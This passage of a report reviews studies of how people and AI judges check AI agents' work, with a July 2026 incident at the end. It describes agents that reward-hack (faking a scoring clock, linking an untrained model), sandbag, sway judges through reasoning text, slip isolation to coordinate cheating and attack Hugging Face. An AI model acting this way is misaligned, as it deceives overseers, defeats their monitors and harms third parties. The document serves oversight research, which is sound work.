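A reviewer who opens the log may still miss errors in it. Logs and transcripts are long, so developers have built displays that summarise them, turn them into diagrams or link each finding to a screenshot. Researchers have tested several of these displays on people who had to decide whether an AI agent had done a task correctly. People usually understood the agent's work better and found it easier to review with a good display, but they did not reliably catch more errors.

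None of these experiments used safety reports or professional auditors. Most participants were technology workers, students or regular users of AI agents, and they judged work such as price comparisons and spreadsheets. Like safety reviewers, though, most of them had to judge finished work from a record of how the agent did it. In the most useful experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could measure whether participants were correct as well as whether they were convinced.

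### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, a research system in which an AI agent browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. Magentic-UI's standard display lists the agent's plan and every action, with short summaries and screenshots. The paper reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

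In the first study, participants used the standard display while the agent worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, one participant believed that the agent had added three items to a food order, as recorded in the log, although the browser showed only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

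The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also answer that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | What it showed | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
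| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier. Participants' reasons for their mistakes are more informative. Six of the 12 justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process looked reasonable, and one of them wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because it can show that the agent visited the right page without showing that it misread the price there.

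Removing the process made participants go back to the full record more often. Those using the specification did so eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations, and one of them complained that the context was "very torn apart".

For the third study, the researchers therefore added the specification to the full record. Each requirement was marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. They had about five minutes for each answer, and half of the answers were wrong.

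Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9%) with the standard display and 37 (77.1%) with the new one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

When participants caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The most worrying result concerned participants' confidence, which they rated from 1 to 7.

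| Judgment | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Caught a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the standard display, people felt much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, but this difference disappeared with the new display. In Lee and See's terms, their confidence had lost its resolution. A laboratory rule requiring a second opinion whenever a reviewer approves a report without much confidence would have caught some of the mistakes made with the standard display, but it would have been almost useless with the new one. The averages for wrongly accepted answers are based on only 11 judgments per display, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

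Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The ticks reflected the agent's own account, so the display showed one even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. People also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

The study was too small to rule out an effect on accuracy, with a confidence interval running from a moderate loss to a large gain. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Safety reviewers can rarely repeat a whole audit, so they may depend more on what the display shows them.

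Taken at face value, the results imply that someone who was 70% sure an answer was right should become about 82% sure after a participant with the standard display accepted it, and about 84% sure after a participant with the new display did. The new display therefore made almost no difference to how much others should rely on a reviewer's approval.

### Diagrams of a finished run

A second experiment found a clearer benefit. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the record of a finished run into a diagram. Each box is an operation, such as reading a file, and the lines show how data passed between them. A reviewer can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or rerun the step.

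Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed two or three runs each. In some sessions they had the diagram, and in others only a chat window with the original request, a list of completed steps and the results. Every run had gone wrong, either because the agent made a mistake or because the request did not match what the user needed. Participants recognised the failure in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

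The benefit depended on the type of error. The last column gives an invented example of a similar fault in an AI-run safety audit.

| What went wrong | Caught without diagram | Caught with diagram | Similar fault in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | The agent files two models' results under each other's names |
| The request left out one of three lists of books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 | The seed instructions leave out a type of behaviour |
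| The agent read the old customer reviews but did not use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 | The agent lists the crashed runs but still counts them as resisted attacks |
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | An AI judge mistakes compliance for a refusal |

The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. One participant noticed the missing list because the diagram had two branches instead of three. The mistake about the CV left no such sign, because the agent had carried out the right step but got the content wrong. A diagram probably would not have revealed the problem in the saboteur audit either. The agent ran the scenarios, had them scored and summarised the results in the proper order, but left the decisive evidence out of its summary.

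Wu and colleagues also used screen recordings to see how people had reached their judgments. Those who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who checked only the diagram were right in 0 of 2. Those who looked at both but treated them separately were right in 4 of 8. People who compared sources with each other were right most often, in 17 of 23 sessions. For example, they checked the request against the output, or reran a step to see whether its result matched the final one. In the remaining three sessions, the recordings showed no clear checking, and all three judgments were wrong.

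Comparing sources seems to have mattered at least as much as having the diagram. People who compared sources without a diagram were right in 6 of 10 sessions, slightly better than those who looked at the diagram and the output without comparing them. With a diagram, people who compared sources were right in 11 of 13 sessions. But participants chose how to work, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to compare sources and better at finding errors. Some may also have started comparing only after they noticed something odd. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell some participants to compare sources and others not to.

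A larger problem is that every run contained an error. A participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%, so the diagram may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling good work from bad.

The two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants always had the full record and the new display only reorganised it, whereas participants in the Trace2Flow study had very little of the record unless they had the diagram. Together, the experiments suggest that giving reviewers a usable record helps them much more than rearranging one they already have.

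The two displays also used different sources. Trace2Flow built its diagram from recorded tool calls and their results, while the green ticks reflected what the agent claimed. However, an AI model drew the diagram, and Wu and colleagues developed and checked the tool on the same tasks they used in the experiment. On an unfamiliar audit, the tool could show a connection that never existed or leave out a real one.

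### Better understanding and greater trust

People can also understand a process much better without becoming better at judging its result. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to display a model's chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words for a single question. Eighteen people read reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, either as plain text or in one of two visual layouts that grouped it into phases and summarised each one.

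Participants described the model's strategy better with either layout than with plain text, with median scores of 1.5 and 1.0 out of 2, and found the task easier. But 17 of the 18 judged the model's answer correctly with plain text, 17 with one layout and 16 with the other. The questions were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement, so the experiment can't show whether the layouts would help with harder ones.

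Some participants became more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly check its own work, but most said that understanding the reasoning increased their trust. That trust may be misplaced if the chain of thought leaves out information the model used, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sometimes did. A clearer layout would make such a chain of thought easier to follow but would not supply the missing information.

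*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should take part in the work instead of reviewing it afterwards. The paper's spreadsheet agent, Pista, pauses after each important change, explains it and shows the formula behind it. The user can ask a question or correct that step before the agent continues. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with an agent that made all its changes at once.

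Participants explained Pista's work in more detail than the other agent's and said they trusted Pista more. But they met a similar share of the task's requirements with each agent (53% with Pista and 50% with the other). They found slightly more problems per session with Pista (2.12 compared with 1.75), though this count included problems that the software pointed out, and the paper doesn't report the difference as statistically significant. One participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

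Sabouri and colleagues see this trust as well founded, because people who checked more carefully trusted the agent more. They also report that participants caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet. Some probably did, but success rates were similar, so the effect on the finished work was probably small. Trust rose much more clearly than performance, so the study doesn't show that trust became better calibrated.

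Taking part would also be a problem for an independent reviewer. Twelve of the 16 participants felt more ownership of the result when they used Pista. This is good for an analyst preparing a spreadsheet, but a safety reviewer who approved every step of an audit would later judge their own decisions. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own work for a company for much the same reason. A laboratory could have its own staff approve the scenarios and scoring rules during the audit, and ask someone else to review the finished report.

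In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) observed ten biologists using Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. Of the participants in these studies, the biologists were the most like expert reviewers. They answered a questionnaire about how much seeing the agent's explanations, its code and a second AI system's checks had increased their trust. Their data had no answer key, so the study can't show whether that trust was justified or which kinds of evidence made people more accurate.

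All ten experts inspected images when checking the work, and eight had trouble following what the agent was doing as it worked. The agent produced 75 charts and other visualisations, none of them interactive, and four participants switched to an image viewer they already knew. One participant got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. These experts wanted to examine the underlying evidence with familiar tools. Safety reviewers may similarly need transcripts they can search and filter themselves more than charts chosen by the agent.

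Experts also check some steps more closely than others. In an earlier trial of the same tool, a biologist carefully inspected the first outlines the agent drew around cells, then moved on to later stages, saying that other people would scrutinise the outlines more. When several people read a safety report in turn, each may likewise assume that someone else has checked the scenarios.

### Explanations that mislead

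Some explanations make people less accurate because people treat being given an explanation as a reason to agree. Hugie and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were right. Sabouri and colleagues describe a later study of agents that show their plan before acting, in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled people. Wen and colleagues' models learned to write persuasive arguments that had a similar effect.

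Experts may be especially likely to trust an AI system's mistake when they have made the same mistake themselves. Hugie and colleagues describe a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when these agreed with their own initial errors.

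Reviewers can naturally check an agent by comparing its process with what they would have done themselves, as several participants in the Magentic-UI studies did. The comparison can expose an odd choice, but it fails if the reviewer would have made the same mistake. For example, a reviewer who would also have forgotten to test whether a model deceives other AI agents will see nothing wrong with a list of scenarios that omits that test. To catch the omission, the laboratory could ask someone to list the necessary tests before seeing the agent's list.

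The agents in the Magentic-UI and Trace2Flow studies made ordinary mistakes, and nobody had altered their records to look convincing. A staged record would probably be harder to detect than those mistakes. Readers in the *Hearsay* experiment missed most of the altered records, and altered reasoning can mislead AI judges too. A reviewer who says the process looks reasonable is therefore judging only its appearance, unless they have checked at least some of the steps against other evidence.

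### Designs that encourage checking

Designers can reply that these experiments tested poor displays and that a better one would prompt people to think. There is some evidence for this. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people consider a decision more carefully before accepting an AI system's advice, reduced over-reliance. But Hugie and colleagues note that participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A company that chooses a review tool based on staff preference could therefore end up with a less effective one.

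In a safety review, a forcing function could hide the agent's verdict until the reviewer has read five randomly chosen transcripts and recorded a verdict of their own. This would take time, but the reviewer would form an opinion before the agent's explanation could influence it. None of these studies tested this version, and it would not help if the fault appeared in only a few transcripts.

Another approach is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking worth the effort. Sabouri and colleagues suggest showing the rule behind a change instead of everything it affected. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula once. An auditing agent's scoring instructions are similar, because a single mistake in them can affect thousands of scores. A reviewer could read the instructions and apply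 them by hand to a few transcripts before looking at any average scores.

A display can also show what the agent failed to do. A participant in the third Magentic-UI study said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. In the second study, another participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other displays gave an impression of confidence. In a safety report, this information would include scenarios the agent planned but never ran, runs that crashed and transcripts it did not read.

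Links in a display are most useful when they connect records that could disagree. In the food order, the log listed three items and the browser showed two. Showing the log beside the browser could have exposed the error, but linking it to the agent's summary would only have shown two matching statements. A display drawn entirely from the agent's own account mostly makes the reviewer more confident. A safety report has the same problem if it links "the model refused" to an AI judge's note saying so. It should link to the model's actual reply and the actions it took.

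Laboratories could test this on their own reviewers by planting errors in some audit reports, leaving others intact, and randomly assigning reviewers to different displays. The intact reports would show whether a display helped people tell good reports from bad or only made them more suspicious. The test would have to be larger than the existing ones. If reviewers caught 54% of faulty reports with one display and 75% with another, researchers would need about 80 judgments of faulty reports per display, compared with 24 in the third Magentic-UI study, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

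## Experiments on AI judges that check the record

Reviewers with 100,000 transcripts can't read them all, so they hand most of the checking to AI judges. Researchers have tested such judges on transcripts where the researchers already knew what the agent had done. Some transcripts come from an evaluator's own tests of AI models, which are close to safety work, and the rest come from tasks such as web shopping and customer support. In all the experiments, the judges read records or single replies rather than finished safety reports, so the results apply to the scoring that a report relies on.

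### Testing judges on transcripts that people have reviewed

METR (2025) had begun using AI judges in its evaluations but could not reliably tell how much the judges missed, so it built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which agents running on 21 models work on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found that 1,014 were benign and 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort a test result. METR tested the judges only on the reviewed transcripts because it expects about 6% of the labels on the others to be wrong.

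The tests covered reward hacking, which means cheating on a task's score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability and could make a dangerous model look safe. In one example of reward hacking, an agent had to make a training program run faster, and handed in a link to the original model instead of training a new one. METR found 103 natural transcripts with reward hacking but none with the most serious kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model often mentioned these instructions in its chain of thought, and METR had another model edit the mentions out.

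Each judge read a transcript in chunks, gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and explained the score. METR measured the judges' performance when they flagged 5% of the benign runs, about as many false alarms as its staff could check during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Hiding the chain of thought from the judges made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code, although METR had few such runs to compare. It clearly reduced their detection of sandbagging, because an agent that fails on purpose may show this only in its reasoning.

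The judges also missed some obvious cases. One agent altered the clock that the scoring program used, so that its code appeared to run 1,000 times faster, and left a comment in the code describing the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. A reviewer who read only that explanation would have trusted the false result more.

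A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* because METR had relied on AI analysts in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They gave METR's original prompt to two of the original judges and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking, an improvement on the year before, and about 80% of the sandbagging, which was almost unchanged. Some of the improvement may not be real, because METR had published 7,179 of the transcripts and the newer models may have seen them in training.

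Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts at all. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. An evaluator who switches to a newer judge should check for refusals, because software that treats a missing verdict as "no flag" would count every refusal as a clean run.

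The 80% figure for sandbagging is probably too optimistic for real cases. Much of the sandbagging in MALT came from models that were told to sandbag, and METR describes many of these examples as obvious. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder test, in which a red team trained models to imitate weaker ones very closely. Methods that used only the models' outputs could not reliably tell sandbagging models from benign ones, even with prompts designed to make a model confess. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising. METR also thinks that transcripts alone may never reveal some sandbagging.

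### How many flags are right

Most of a judge's flags can be wrong even if it catches 98% of bad runs and flags only 5% of benign ones. In an audit of 100,000 runs, 2% of them bad, such a judge would flag 1,960 bad runs and 4,900 benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Benign runs | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All runs | 6,860 | 93,140 | 100,000 |

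Only 1,960 of the 6,860 flags, or 29%, are correct. Benign runs are so much more common than bad ones that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than correctly flagging nearly all of the bad ones. At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 570 hours to check them all.

The share of flags that are wrong rises as the behaviour gets rarer. If 0.1% of the runs were bad, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at this rate, even a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be wrong in about half of its flags. An evaluator can make the judge stricter about what it flags, but then it misses more bad runs. When Hall and Thompson tried harder to catch every real case, they had more false alarms to sort through.

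The flags still help a reviewer decide which runs to read. In the example, a reviewer who opened 50 runs at random would expect to find one bad run, whereas 50 flagged runs would include about 14. Each unflagged run has a 0.04% chance of being bad, down from 2% before flagging. But 40 bad runs remain among them, and a random check of 300 unflagged runs would have only about a 12% chance of including one. If the judge caught 80% of the bad runs, as the best ones did for sandbagging, 400 bad runs would remain unflagged.

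### Estimating how common a behaviour is

A judge that makes many mistakes about individual runs can still help to estimate prevalence, which is the share of all runs that are bad. The raw flag rate in the example is 6.86%, more than three times the true figure. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

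prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the correction gives (0.0686 − 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the correct answer. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, applied the same correction to some of its results.

The corrected estimate is most vulnerable to error in the false-alarm rate, which the evaluator has to measure on a limited number of benign runs. If the judge's true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the corrected prevalence should have been 0.9%, and if it were 4%, 3.0%. In a test on about 1,000 benign runs, roughly as many as people reviewed for MALT, a measured rate of 5% would be consistent with a true rate of about 3.8% to 6.5%, and so with a true prevalence of about 0.4% to 3.2%. A report that gives a corrected figure should therefore include the number of benign runs used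 to measure the judge's errors.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that those runs must also resemble the ones in the audit. A judge that raises false alarms on 5% of coding tasks may have a very different false-alarm rate on conversations with a fictional hospital administrator.

The correction doesn't work for a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations. Without independent human labels, a rate of zero from such a judge doesn't show how high the true rate could be. A judge that flags some runs can also be badly misleading if it misses most of the bad ones. If it catches 20% of the bad runs and never raises a false alarm, a flag rate of 10% means that half of all the runs are bad.

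Comparing two versions of a model is easier because it doesn't require knowing the judge's exact error rates. If those rates are the same for both versions, the version with more flags has more bad runs, unless the difference is due to chance. But the rates may differ, for instance if the newer version writes in a style that the judge flags more often.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but don't seem suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. Safety reports often have to answer questions that require catching nearly every case. A prevalence estimate can support "about 2% of runs involved some reward hacking", but not "the model never disabled a monitor", which a single missed run would make false.

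### Changing the judge changes the result

This arithmetic depends on which judge the evaluator picks. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same task of spotting reward hacking and flagged every response that a model rated at least 50 out of 100 for suspicion. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the clean responses, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. At those rates, an audit with 98,000 benign runs would produce about 2,200 false alarms with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and about 34,600 with GPT-5 Nano.

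The four strongest judges that completed every part of the test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and a similar collection of long transcripts with tool use than on the other material. Audit transcripts look more like these long transcripts. Quan and colleagues warn that tool use may not be the cause, because the collections also differ in tasks, length and mix of behaviour.

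The choice of judge can also determine how vulnerable a model appears. Red-teamers use programs called vulnerability scanners, which send a model thousands of attacks and report the share that worked, called the attack success rate. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, a widely used scanner. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models and had two judges score the same replies. One judge was Garak's default, which mostly looks for fixed words and patterns, and the other was a language model, Grok-4.1.

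The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half the replies in six categories, and on 97% in one of those. A pattern-matching judge can, for example, mistake a refusal for a success because the refusal contains a word on the judge's list. Erez and colleagues estimate that a reported success rate could move by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge.

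A third model, GPT-5.2, checked each reply in the 22 categories to determine which judge was right. The table shows how often each judge agreed with GPT-5.2.

| Garak's name for the attack | Default judge | Grok-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% | 98.0% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% | 60.7% |
| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% | 85.3% |

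The language models did better overall, but the default judge did better than Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories. On Leak Replay, both language models in the table did worse than simple pattern matching. All the judges did badly on Topic, probably because the scanner doesn't define success clearly enough. An average over all categories doesn't show these differences, so a reader concerned about a specific attack should ask for the judge's accuracy on that attack.

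These accuracy figures measure agreement with another AI system, GPT-5.2. Erez and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against human labels for 200 replies and found 93% agreement, but the paper's first author was the only human labeller. The disagreement between the judges doesn't depend on GPT-5.2, and a reviewer with a second judge and the saved replies can measure it in any audit without knowing the right answers. If a report lists 3 successes in 200 attacks and a second judge counts 15, someone needs to read the replies on which the two judges differ.

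### Cheating or honest failure

In a real audit, judges have to separate misconduct from ordinary mistakes, which are usually much more common. An agent's score can be too high because the agent cheated or because it made errors that the scoring didn't detect. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested this with an agent that had to match orders with delivery records. The agent could see its score, the share of orders marked complete, and could raise it dishonestly, for example by marking an order complete without checking it. Software replayed each run to establish what had happened.

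In 14 of 60 runs, the agent used one of the known ways to inflate its score, and in 35 it failed honestly. With one prompt, a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 4 of the 14 and flagged none of the honest failures. With another prompt it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. The second prompt made the judge flag more runs of both kinds without making it much better at telling them apart. A more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. Two fixed rules written specifically for these kinds of cheating caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure.

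The rules did not help the judge catch a trick they did not cover. In 30 scripted runs, the agent completed extra orders that nobody had asked for, which raised the share of orders marked complete. Gemini usually described this correctly but never called it manipulation, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. A judge's description of a run can therefore be more useful than its verdict, and a reviewer could search the descriptions for actions that the judge described but did not flag.

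The small judge had the opposite problem, reaching correct verdicts but giving false reasons for them. It flagged all 25 runs in the follow-up test and, with the same material, none of 25 similar but honest runs, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A reviewer who checked such an explanation against the log would find it false and might dismiss a correct warning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's adjudicator, by contrast, erred in its verdicts, which were too lenient towards coding agents. Kezendirane's exact rates would probably not carry over to other audits, because they come from only 14 natural cases of cheating and a simple invented task.

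### What judges miss when they see only the outcome

Some judges read only the request and the final answer or score, not the record. This takes little compute, but *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that it can't detect reward hacking, because whether a result is a hack depends on how the agent obtained it.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how misleading such a judge can be. He simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent handled refund requests correctly, then inserted a single fault into copies of the agent's runs. In one kind of faulty run, the agent paid a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. The customer received the same reply either way, so a judge that read only the request and the reply could not detect the fault.

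The judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, nevertheless flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs for each of the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. A developer could publish those figures as evidence that the judge partly works. But it flagged the clean originals of those runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore proposes a different measure:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

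For these faults, the answer was zero. The judge treated some ordinary replies as faults, and flagged 13 of 17 clean runs in which the customer was due a full refund. Across all scenarios, it flagged 33 of 100 clean runs. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

An even smaller judge, which did see every step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the main test, including clean ones. Its 99% catch rate would be misleading in a report that left out the clean runs.

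When Mohammadi showed the 14-billion-parameter model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs with these hidden faults and none of the 100 clean runs. In a later test, the same model saw every step but was asked only whether the reply was good, and its paired discrimination on the hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. A report that cites an AI judge's review of the full transcripts is therefore incomplete without the judge's instructions.

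When the judge checked every step, it missed a different kind of error because it rarely compared the final reply with the record. In some runs the agent did everything correctly and then added an invented statement. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the record. The judge approved all six steps and declared the run clean with 92% confidence. Of the four invented statements in the test, it caught one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. An auditing agent's closing summary can contain the same kind of false claim, so it needs a separate check, such as the one Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector performs on coding agents' reports.

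Mohammadi asked the same judge three times and took a majority vote, which tripled the cost and produced no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the invented statements, and in 32 of those cases all three answers had missed the problem. Erez and colleagues took a vote among three different models, which did slightly worse than the best of the three alone. Agreement between several judges gives the reader of a report little reassurance if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

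The faults Mohammadi planted were artificial and easy to define, and he tested only two small models on one invented support desk. In 60 runs where a model rather than a script controlled the agent, fixed rules and a check of the final outcome marked 13 as faulty. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of those 13. A developer could still copy the method by planting faults in clean audit transcripts, running its judge on both versions and publishing both flag rates.

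### When the reasoning text changes the verdict

A judge that reads the full transcript also reads the agent's chain of thought, which can mislead it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether nine AI judges could tell if agents had succeeded at tasks on websites, using 800 records of the agents' work. The researchers then changed the reasoning text but kept every action and screenshot the same, so any change in the verdict had to come from the text.

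The altered text raised the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge accepted as successes, by up to 90% in relative terms. For GPT-4o, the published figures imply a rise from about 29% to about 56% under the most effective kind of alteration. OpenAI's o4-mini was more robust, and under another kind of alteration its rate roughly doubled, but only from about 6% to 14%. In one run, the agent booked the wrong date and the judge correctly called it a failure. With the altered text, the judge called the run a success, although the record still showed the agent clicking on the wrong date.

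Judges also erred when agents wrote the reasoning themselves. The researchers ran two versions of an agent that differed only in their instructions about how to reason. Both completed nearly the same share of 50 tasks, but two judges overstated the success rate of one version by 20 and 23 percentage points. An agent could therefore get better verdicts because of how it writes its reasoning, even if nobody tampers with its record afterwards. If developers train an agent on such a judge's verdicts, it may learn to write that way, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to win human approval for wrong answers.

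A judge's accuracy on the unaltered records did not predict how much the altered text would change its judgments. Judges with similar accuracy differed widely, so a good result on a dataset such as MALT doesn't rule out this weakness.

The researchers tried several defences, none of which removed the effect. A prompt warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the rise in false positives from 27 percentage points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length before answering cut the rise from about 36 points to 22.

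The defences also made the judges stricter about everything, and the stronger ones reduced the share of genuine successes that the judges recognised by 10 to 20 points. Removing the reasoning text altogether leaves nothing to manipulate, but some judges then misread what the agent was doing, and the share of genuine successes that o4-mini recognised fell by about 13 points.

The nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The agents worked on websites they could not alter, but an agent with access to files and programs might be able to change the other evidence too. GPT-5 supplied some of the correct answers, although the researchers validated its labels against human judgments.

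*Gaming the Judge* recommends judges that check the claims in an agent's reasoning against observable evidence, but its researchers did not build one. In a safety audit, a judge could first list what the agent did, using only the log and the tool results. It could then read the chain of thought and mark every claim that the list contradicts or doesn't support. A person could read the runs in which the list and the chain of thought differ.

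Checking the record would work best for claims about actions, such as whether the agent ran a test or changed a file. It would help much less with sandbagging, where the log may show only that the agent failed a task. METR's judges relied on the chain of thought to catch sandbagging. If a model left its intention out of that text, a judge that checks the record would have no claim to check.

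## An investigation that relied on AI analysts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to message each other and used the messages to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Three outside researchers investigated what the agents had done and why. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to analysis agents, which are AI systems that read existing transcripts and write up their findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains how they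 used this work and where it fell short.

This is the best-documented case of people relying on AI-written findings in a real safety investigation. The three researchers wrote the published report themselves, but first had to review more than a thousand pages by AI analysts. Unlike in the saboteur audit, nobody knew the right answers in advance, so the only known mistakes are the ones the investigators noticed.

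### Six days and over a thousand pages

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board the agents had used, which held over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free API credits for its models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Progress |
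|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | A partial draft that drew no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A fuller draft, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete set, which showed how the agents had organised their work |

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimated that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. If each novel has 100,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to finish.

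The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, so an agent often managed a large team of sub-agents. For questions about how the OpenAI agents had behaved, the work usually went as follows:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
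2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and went back to some of the transcripts for context.
3. The agent wrote up how common the behaviour was and described the most notable examples.
4. The investigators read the write-up and opened some of the passages it cited.

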